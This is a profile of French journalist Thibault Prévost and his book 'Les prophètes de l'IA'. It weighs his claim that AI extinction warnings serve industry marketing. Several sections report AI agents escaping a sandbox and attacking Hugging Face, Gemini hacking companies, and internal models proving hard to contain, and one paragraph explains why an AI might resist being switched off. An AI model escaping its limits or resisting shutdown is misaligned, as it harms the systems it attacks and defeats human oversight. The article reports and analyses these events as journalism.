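# Thibault Prévost, French technology journalist and author of "Les prophètes de l'IA"

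## Who is Thibault Prévost, and how did they come to write about AI?

Thibault Prévost is a French freelance journalist who writes about digital technology and the companies that sell it. Prévost's book *Les prophètes de l'IA* ("The Prophets of AI"), published in October 2024, treats public warnings that AI could wipe out humanity as part of what Silicon Valley is selling. In the column *L'IA va tous nous tuer* ("AI is going to kill us all"), Prévost (2026) called a week of alarmed coverage a failure of journalism that suited the AI industry very well. The column appeared on Arrêt sur images, a French subscription website that analyses and criticises the media.

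### Career

In its foreign-rights notice for *Les prophètes de l'IA*, the publisher Lux Éditeur describes Prévost as a freelance journalist specialising in new technologies who has worked for ten years for various French media, including Arrêt sur images. In *Book club : « Technologie du coup d'État » de Thibault Prévost*, a review for the digital-culture magazine Fisheye Immersive, the journalist Zoé Terouinard (2026) also mentions a period at the online magazine Slate in the early 2010s, but gives no exact dates and cites no article from it. Terouinard also puts the career at about ten years, although someone at Slate in the early 2010s would have been writing for well over ten years by October 2026. Both ten-year figures are probably rounded, and a start in the first half of the 2010s is consistent with both accounts unless Terouinard's figure is taken literally.

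Neither Lux nor Terouinard mentions any training, a first job, or the year in which Prévost began writing for Arrêt sur images.

The book reviewed there is Prévost's second. Like the first, it appeared in the series "Futur proche" ("Near future"), but its subject shifts from the forecasters of apocalypse to the young engineers who took control of the US federal government's data under Donald Trump. Terouinard calls Prévost the "technocritique" columnist of Arrêt sur images. The French word covers criticism of technology as a political and social matter, which is broader than reviewing products or reporting on the industry.

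### Arrêt sur images

Arrêt sur images ("Freeze-frame") began in 1995 as a weekly programme on the French public television channel La Cinquième, later France 5. The journalist Daniel Schneidermann created and presented it. When the channel dropped it in 2007, he moved it to the web and asked viewers to pay for it. The site still publishes a filmed weekly discussion, along with news articles and columns, and its main subject is still how other media report events.

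Readers pay for the site directly. The subscription advertised beside Prévost's August 2026 column, *Tout le monde déteste l'algorithme* ("Everybody hates the algorithm"), cost 5 euros a month or 50 euros a year, with a rate of 2 euros a month for students, the unemployed and people in insecure work. The site carries no advertising, so the technology companies Prévost writes about cannot put pressure on it by withdrawing advertisements. Subscribers vote each week on which pieces to open to everyone. The site's employees own it and have managed it jointly since the autumn of 2021.

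The best evidence on who reads the site is a March 2022 survey, which Médianes, a consultancy working with the site's staff, analysed in its *Compte-rendu de l'étude d'audience 2022* (2022). About seven in ten of the 6,476 respondents were subscribers. Respondents chose to take part through the site's own channels, so the results describe its committed readers better than its casual ones. 79% said they came for the site's independence and its investigation and analysis of the media, and 63.7% for its editorial line, tone and values. Only 18.5% were under 35. The other outlet they named most often was Mediapart, an investigative news site, and Médianes noted a leaning towards independent left-wing media.

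Few of them work in the trades that Prévost writes about. Answering an open question about occupation, 467 respondents gave jobs in computing, digital technology or engineering, 131 gave jobs in journalism or the press, and 951 worked in teaching, research or training. The survey is more than four years old and had no question about Prévost. Still, it suggests that his readers are educated, mostly middle-aged or older, and already inclined to distrust the way the press handles a story, rather than AI specialists who would check a technical claim for themselves.

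Columns are a central part of what these readers pay for. In the same survey, 61.9% said they followed Schneidermann's daily column, slightly more than watched the weekly programme. The site lists more than two dozen past and present columns, including Prévost's "Clic gauche" ("left click"), a pun on the mouse button and the political left. Prévost's byline appears there on two pieces from August and September 2026.

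Columnists on the site may take sides openly, and "Clic gauche" is not neutral technology reporting. The introduction to the August piece welcomes the spreading protests against AI and data centres, and urges the French left to take up criticism of technology before the presidential election.

### The turn to AI

It is less clear how Prévost moved from new technologies in general to AI. Neither the publisher's notice nor Terouinard's sketch of the author cites any article Prévost wrote on AI before the book, or gives Prévost's reasons for taking up the subject.

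The publisher, Lux Éditeur, traces the book's subject to 2023, when ChatGPT brought generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content) into public debate. The people who had built the software, and were growing richer from it, then announced that it might destroy humanity and called for a moratorium on research. In its notice for the book, Lux asks whether this was extreme marketing or a real threat. The question concerns the speakers' motives as much as the machines, and Prévost, who writes for a media-criticism site, is well placed to ask it.

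A remark Prévost made when the first book came out suggests the same. In an earlier interview with the magazine, quoted by Terouinard, they described AI as "only a pseudoscientific screen" in front of an ideological narrative. On this view, the technology matters less than the story its makers tell about it. This is what Prévost thought by 2024, though, and may not be what first drew them to the subject.

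## What does "Les prophètes de l'IA" argue, and how was it published?

*Les prophètes de l'IA* appeared on 3 October 2024 with the subtitle *Pourquoi la Silicon Valley nous vend l'apocalypse* ("Why Silicon Valley is selling us the apocalypse"). It is about the entrepreneurs, researchers and investors who predict that AI will either save humanity or destroy it. According to Lux Éditeur's summary, the book argues that AI cannot bring about the end of the world, and that the people who claim otherwise do so to keep control of it.

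### Publication and reception

Lux is a publishing house in Montréal. Two historians founded it in 1995 under another name, and it became Lux Éditeur in 2002. It specialises in the history of the Americas and in left-libertarian politics, which opposes concentrated power in both the state and private business. It has sold books in France since the late 1990s, so a French journalist could reach French readers through it. Its politics also suit a book about the power of very rich companies.

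Lux Éditeur lists the book at 216 pages, while a library catalogue lists the Lux Éditeur edition at 207. Both counts probably describe the same edition, since cataloguers usually record the last numbered page and publishers often include blank and unnumbered pages.

"Les prophètes de l'IA" does not seem to have been published in translation. In its English notice, the publisher offers foreign rights and mentions no edition in another language, and public libraries in Massachusetts lend the ebook in French.

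Little information is available about the book's reception. Lux Éditeur's notice quotes no reviews and lists no prizes or sales figures. The Fisheye Immersive interview and the second book suggest interest, but neither shows what critics thought of the argument or whether Prévost responded to them.

### The argument

Lux has published two summaries of the book, a French one for readers and a shorter English one for foreign publishers. Neither is signed by Prévost. One line of the French summary is written in an author's voice: "for the purposes of this book, we will call them the 'prophets'". Prévost may have written that line, but publishers often write blurbs in the author's voice, so it is safest to attribute the wording of both summaries to Lux.

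According to its publisher, Lux Éditeur, "Les prophètes de l'IA" argues that AI start-ups in Silicon Valley, which has always been fertile ground for eccentric spiritual movements, now sell investors the imminent end of time. In their story, AI becomes so intelligent that it is divine, able to save humanity or to annihilate it. The industry used to sell progress and the future, but now sells "metamorphosis" and "the end of history". The publisher does not spell out why this change matters commercially, but buyers cannot check a promised transformation of humanity until it happens, whereas they can check whether a product is better than last year's.

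Lux, the publisher, describes the people who tell this story as mostly white men from the academic and business elites, educated at Stanford, Oxford, Harvard or MIT. They include engineers, researchers, philosophers, company heads, investors and billionaires, and almost every week one of them delivers an "oracle" in the press. Lux notes that others call them "doomers" or techno-oligarchs.

This is a very broad group. "Doomer" usually means someone who thinks AI is likely to destroy humanity, and some doomers want the AI companies shut down. A philosopher who wants OpenAI closed and an investor who owns part of it may both talk about extinction but want different things. Calling them both prophets makes sense if the point is that their predictions have the same effect on the public, but it is less useful for explaining why they make those predictions.

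The word "prophet" also fits the subtitle a little awkwardly, because a prophet normally believes in the apocalypse, while someone who sells it need not. Prévost's remark that AI is a screen for an ideological narrative leaves room for sincere believers, since people can profit from an ideology they hold in good faith. On that reading, the book does not need to show that AI executives are lying.

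What do the prophets gain? According to Lux Éditeur, they want the public to believe that they are all-powerful, so that they can impose their power more easily. In the English summary, Lux Éditeur calls them "child kings" who play the messiah to sustain "shock and awe" and keep control of their tool. Neither summary explains how a frightening prediction produces money or control, but the usual explanation has two parts:

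- **Money.** If a product might destroy the world, it must be extraordinarily powerful, and investors will pay a great deal for a share in something that powerful.
- **Control.** If the product is also dangerous, governments will want experts to handle it, and most of the experts work for the companies. Those companies can then help to write rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot. This is regulatory capture, the shaping of rules by the companies they are meant to restrain, to those companies' benefit.

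There is some evidence for the second part. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Such a licence would restrain OpenAI, but it would also hinder newcomers. Others have made criticisms similar to Prévost's. Some newspapers raised the suspicion of regulatory capture in 2023, well before his book, and academic researchers have also compared AI executives to prophets.

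The boldest claim is that AI cannot end the world. Lux Éditeur makes it only in the English summary, without qualification or a supporting reason. The French blurb mocks the prediction that AI will end the world but doesn't deny it.

This claim needs its own argument, because a warning can be true even if the people giving it benefit from it. A vaccine manufacturer profits from fear of an epidemic, but the epidemic may still be real. To show that AI could not cause human extinction, a critic has to discuss how capable AI systems can become, how quickly they might improve themselves, and whether people could keep control of them. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for example, argues that a superintelligent machine would have no built-in desire to preserve itself. Many researchers reply that it would not need one, because a machine pursuing almost any goal would have a reason to resist being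 switched off, since it could not reach the goal once it was off.

LeCun also fits poorly with the idea that the industry as a whole sells the apocalypse. In 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, one of the largest companies in the field, he publicly dismissed the danger of extinction.

In both summaries, the argument ends with the real danger, a threat to civil society and people's freedoms, but they differ on its source. Lux Éditeur names the prophets themselves as the threat in its French blurb and the tool in its English notice. A threat from the prophets calls for limits on the wealth and political influence of a few people, whereas a threat from the tool calls for limits on what anyone, including governments and employers, may do with AI. Lux Éditeur ends the English notice by asking what can be done about an "amalgam of authoritarianism and capitalism", which suggests that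 the prophets are still the main target.

A weaker version of the thesis leaves out the claim that AI is harmless to humanity as a whole. It holds only that predictions of extinction benefit the companies that make them and draw attention away from the power those companies already have. This could be true even if the risk of extinction were real, and it is easier to defend. Prévost has kept to the theme, and the introduction to their September 2026 column describes one warning about AI as an "apocalyptic prophecy".

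### The two public statements of 2023

Lux Éditeur says that the makers of generative AI have both warned of extinction and called for a moratorium. This seems to combine two public statements that appeared about two months apart and had different signatories.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable model at the time. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction.

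| | Open letter, March 2023 | Statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What it asked for | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | That reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war |
| Signatories | More than 30,000 | Hundreds |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Did not sign | Signed |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Did not sign | Signed |
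| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Did not sign | Signed |
| Elon Musk | Signed | Did not sign |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | Did not sign | Signed |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | Signed | Signed |

The heads of the three leading laboratories, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, warned of extinction but did not call for the pause, so the publisher's sentence is wrong about them. The sentence is also imprecise about the request, since the March letter did not ask anyone to pause research on systems up to the level of GPT-4.

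The sentence fits a few other people better. Musk helped found OpenAI but left its board in 2018. Emad Mostaque, who signed the March letter, then ran Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Both may have had a commercial reason to want a pause, since a halt at the level of GPT-4 would have given OpenAI's competitors time to catch up. Musk was setting up a rival company, xAI, that month.

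The March letter was also less apocalyptic than the publisher's account suggests. It warned that society could lose control of AI, but it also discussed AI-generated propaganda and the automation of jobs. Those are the kind of dangers to civil society that, according to the publisher, the prophets' talk of extinction obscures.

Correcting the mistake helps Prévost's case against the laboratory leaders. The May statement committed its signatories to nothing, so they could sign it and go on training larger models the next day. The March letter asked for a pause, which would have delayed the leaders' work and probably cost them money, and they did not sign it. That is what one would expect if talk of extinction were good for business. The pattern is not proof, because an executive might sincerely fear extinction and still think that a pause would only let less careful competitors get ahead.

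Marketing is a much weaker explanation for the other signatories. More than 100 professors of AI signed the May statement, along with specialists in pandemics, climate, nuclear disarmament, philosophy and the social sciences. Most of them had no obvious product to sell. Bengio, a university professor and one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, signed both texts, including the one that asked the companies to stop. Some signatories might have wanted attention or research funding, or sincerely believed that the danger was real.

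The lists give signatories' names and positions but not their shareholdings, so it is impossible to tell from them exactly how many signatories were disinterested. A university post does not rule out shares or consulting fees, and neither does a nonprofit's name on a letter. Jaan Tallinn, one of the founders of the Future of Life Institute, was an early investor in Anthropic. He signed the letter asking for the pause even though that investment gave him a financial reason to oppose it.

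## What has Prévost written about AI since the book, and how well does it hold up?

In mid-September 2026 Prévost returned to the book's subject in the column *L'IA va tous nous tuer*, subtitled "anatomy of a journalistic failure". In the introduction, he listed three causes of the previous week's media panic: a hack by a "civilisation" of machines, an apocalyptic prophecy from an OpenAI and Anthropic "whistleblower", and estimates of the probability of extinction. He did not name the whistleblower or any newspaper there.

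Prévost makes two claims here, that journalists covered the week's news badly and that AI companies benefited. Either could be right without the other.

In the August column on the protests against AI and data centres, Prévost called Silicon Valley's project "mortifère", or deadly, and wrote that opposition to it had finally become mainstream, in the West as well as in the global South. The danger in that column comes from what the companies are doing, rather than from the machines, as in the September headlines.

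### The three stories

The hacking story concerned AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. In mid-July a large group of OpenAI's agents got out of a "sandbox", a closed test environment without an internet connection, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *Le storytelling autour de la sécurité des agents IA*, by the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach (2026), criticises sensationalist storytelling and notes that many journalists compared the attack to cyberpunk science fiction. According to Manach, OpenAI had the attack analysed by people who had no experience of cybersecurity but were convinced that agents would overtake humans within months and might wipe out some or all of humanity.

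The word "civilisation" probably came from *The rise and fall of agent civilizations* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's video version of an essay he had written the week before. Others disliked the word too. *Aparecen tres 'civilizaciones' de agentes autónomos de OpenAI* (2026), an article on the Spanish news site Qué!, argued that the problem was less what the agents had done than how people were describing it.

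That objection is fair, because "civilisation" suggests a people with its own culture and aims, and agents can divide up a task without having either. But Manach and Qué! both treat the attack itself as real. Whatever one calls the software, it is a serious failure when it leaves its test environment and breaks into another company's systems.

Manach also suggested that the hype may have helped persuade more than a hundred companies to sign an open letter OpenAI published in late August about the dangers of AI agents. He wrote that a growing number of security professionals thought the threat was somewhat overestimated. This helps Prévost's argument, because OpenAI's own agents caused the incident and OpenAI then led the public response.

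The "whistleblower" is almost certainly Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher whose employers and resignation date match Prévost's description. Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from very large amounts of text. He announced his resignation in a series of posts on X, which drew tens of millions of views within hours, according to Amine Baba Aissa's *Il démissionne et accuse les géants de l'IA* (2026).

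Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build a self-improving superintelligence without knowing how to control it. Coxon wrote that the people building advanced AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that some executives and senior researchers are more frightened in private than they admit in public. Open Magazine's *AI could kill us all* (2026) cautions that nobody can independently verify the claim about private fears.

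Prévost put "whistleblower" in quotation marks, which suggests he doubts the label. A whistleblower usually discloses hidden facts about wrongdoing, often with documents. Coxon mostly made predictions about future systems, and outsiders cannot check the main claim about hidden facts in the posts. But Coxon also accused two companies of recklessness by name, so "prophecy" does not fully describe the posts either.

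The best-known probability came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. In a reply to Coxon, Hubinger confirmed that researchers at the company believe AI could kill all humans, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Open Magazine explained that this was a personal estimate, not an official one. Hubinger considered the risk from current models low but worried about a later superintelligence.

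The headline of Atlantico's *10% de chances d'être tous éliminés de la surface de la planète* (10 September 2026) omits much of that context. It gives the 10% figure without a timeframe and refers to the fears of the "leaders" of Anthropic and OpenAI, although Hubinger leads a research team at Anthropic, not the company. The accompanying photograph shows humanoid robots at a demonstration in Warsaw in favour of regulating AI.

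So the charge of bad journalism fits only some of the week's coverage. Open Magazine, an Indian publication, set out Hubinger's qualifications the day after Coxon resigned. French readers could find a sceptical account that week. Atlantico asked several specialists what the 10% figure was worth, and Manach's long critique appeared the day Coxon resigned.

### Who gains from the warnings

A warning about AI can serve as extreme marketing and also describe a real threat, though Lux Éditeur contrasted the two. Its truth depends on what AI systems can do and whether people can control them, not on who gains from it through money, rules or reputation.

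A good example for Prévost's side came at the end of the same week. On 12 September Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. The essay opens with the benefits, including the hope that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, then turns to the dangers. This is close to the pattern the book's publisher describes.

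Amodei also writes openly in the essay that Anthropic set out to show that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and to get AI companies to compete on safety. If safety is a competitive advantage, a company with a reputation for caution gains when customers are worried. He mentions that critics have accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public, with talk of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. They disagreed over whether the industry should police itself, and Karpf proposed that people stop entrusting Amodei with so much power.

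A week after the essay, Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter the success of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources. Astra, released on 3 September, already accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by the payments company Ramp, against about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. Lisa Imperatrice (2026) drew the same contrast for French readers in *Anthropic appelle à ralentir la course à l'IA*.

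This is weaker evidence against Anthropic than it seems. Amodei had asked for slower progress, not a halt, and warned that progress would still seem fast. One of the Reuters sources said Anthropic was evaluating the new model's safety as part of the decision. As with the pause proposed in 2023, a company may also sincerely want a general slowdown but refuse to slow down alone.

The story also complicates Karpf's point. A slowdown would protect Anthropic's lead if it is ahead and give it time to catch up if it is falling behind. Critics can find a selfish motive in either case, so finding one is weak evidence of why Amodei wrote the essay. Better evidence would be a choice that hurt Anthropic's business, such as holding back a finished model while a competitor took its customers.

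Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, has made an accusation much like Prévost's and spoken of a "marketing of fear". Mensch knows the business from the inside, but Mistral competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, and strict rules based on extreme dangers could burden it too. By the standard Prévost applies to Amodei, Mensch's remark is also convenient for him.

Fear did not stop Anthropic from raising about $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Its share prospectus includes existential risk among the warnings to investors. A buyer might read the warning as a sign of how powerful the product is, and Prévost's argument depends on that effect. But American companies list risks in a prospectus mainly because investors can sue them over serious ones that they leave out. Lawyers have reason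 to include even remote dangers, so the warning is poor evidence of either an advertising strategy or an expectation of catastrophe among the directors.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, drew the opposite commercial conclusion from the same fears. On 12 September he confirmed that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, saying that concerns about AI safety made it a bad time. The Straits Times also reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion in July, while Anthropic's had topped $65 billion by the end of that month, so Altman may have had other reasons to wait. If his stated reason is the real one, fears about AI safety delayed a very large sale of shares.

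The employees' letter is harder to explain as marketing. In July 2026 more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, so a slowdown could cost the signatories money. They might still have acted out of self-interest, since employees of the leading companies could gain from rules that hold back newcomers. But a company promoting its products would not normally want its engineers to ask the government to control the speed of their work.

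Frightened readers don't necessarily side with the companies, either. *Fin du monde* (2026), published by the French left-wing activist site Contre Attaque, takes the danger of extinction entirely seriously and blames a handful of tech "oligarchs", who answer to nobody. Its politics are close to Prévost's, but it reaches the opposite conclusion about the risk. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, according to *A-t-on commencé à perdre le contrôle de l'IA ?* on the French programmers' site Developpez.com.

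This is awkward for the claim that panic pleases the industry, because a moratorium would stop the companies from doing what investors pay them to do. It is also awkward for Prévost, because fear of extinction may bring new supporters to the protest movement he welcomed in his August column.

Prévost's suspicion of regulatory capture remains reasonable. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation for the leading laboratories that would include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026). People far from the French left therefore share Prévost's suspicion, including some who want fewer rules for AI companies. But the government could also block training at Amodei's own company, Anthropic,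 so whether the plan amounts to capture depends on who sets the tests and which companies have to pass them.

### Whether the warnings are true

The financial evidence cannot answer this question, which depends on the machines.

Hubinger's worry rests on recursive self-improvement. An AI system becomes good enough at AI research to help build a better system, which does the same, until progress is too fast for people to follow. If the resulting superintelligence had aims that conflicted with human survival, people might be unable to stop it. Each step is open to dispute. Progress could slow, for instance because experiments take time and computer chips are scarce, or researchers could learn to control each system before building the next. According to Hubinger, Anthropic is working on the control problem but has no plan yet for solving it in a superintelligence, and is not clearly on track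 to find one.

The figure of more than 10% is less useful than the argument. Nobody can calculate the probability from past cases, because there are none, and another researcher with the same information might give 1% or 50%. Journalists who present such a number as a measurement mislead their readers. This supports Prévost's complaint, but discarding the number does not reduce the risk to zero.

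The summer's incidents are more direct evidence. OpenAI's agents left a sandbox, and The Straits Times has also carried a *Wall Street Journal* report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies. These cases show that developers do not always keep current systems within the limits they set. They do not show that a system could defeat every attempt to stop it, or that it would try to, and killing everyone on Earth would require far more than the break-in at Hugging Face did.

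In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026), Axios reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. According to the article, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones that had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

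Rumours of a secret model too powerful to sell may be excellent publicity, but a model that stays inside the laboratory brings in no subscriptions. The tests also matter more than the fears. If outside experts could examine the results, they could judge the danger without having to trust anyone's motives.

One warning came from well outside the American industry, in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), published there in November, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, or runaway self-improvement, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

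The party has no stake in the share price of American AI companies, so Prévost's explanation cannot account for this essay. But China is behind the United States in AI, and a Chinese official might welcome international rules that slow the leader. The essay may also rely on incidents that American companies reported, in which case it repeats existing evidence rather than adding to it. It shows that people with very different interests find the danger plausible, but not that they have confirmed it independently.

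Another account of the danger is closer to Prévost's concerns. Numerama's *L'IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l'humanité ?* (2026), republished from The Conversation, a site for academic writers, goes through five scenarios. They include a superintelligence that pursues its goals regardless of human survival, AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, and AI that helps start a nuclear war. It suggests that the most credible danger may be unemployment, disinformation and social division. A critic who accepted that ranking could defend the weaker version of the book's thesis without dismissing the other scenarios.
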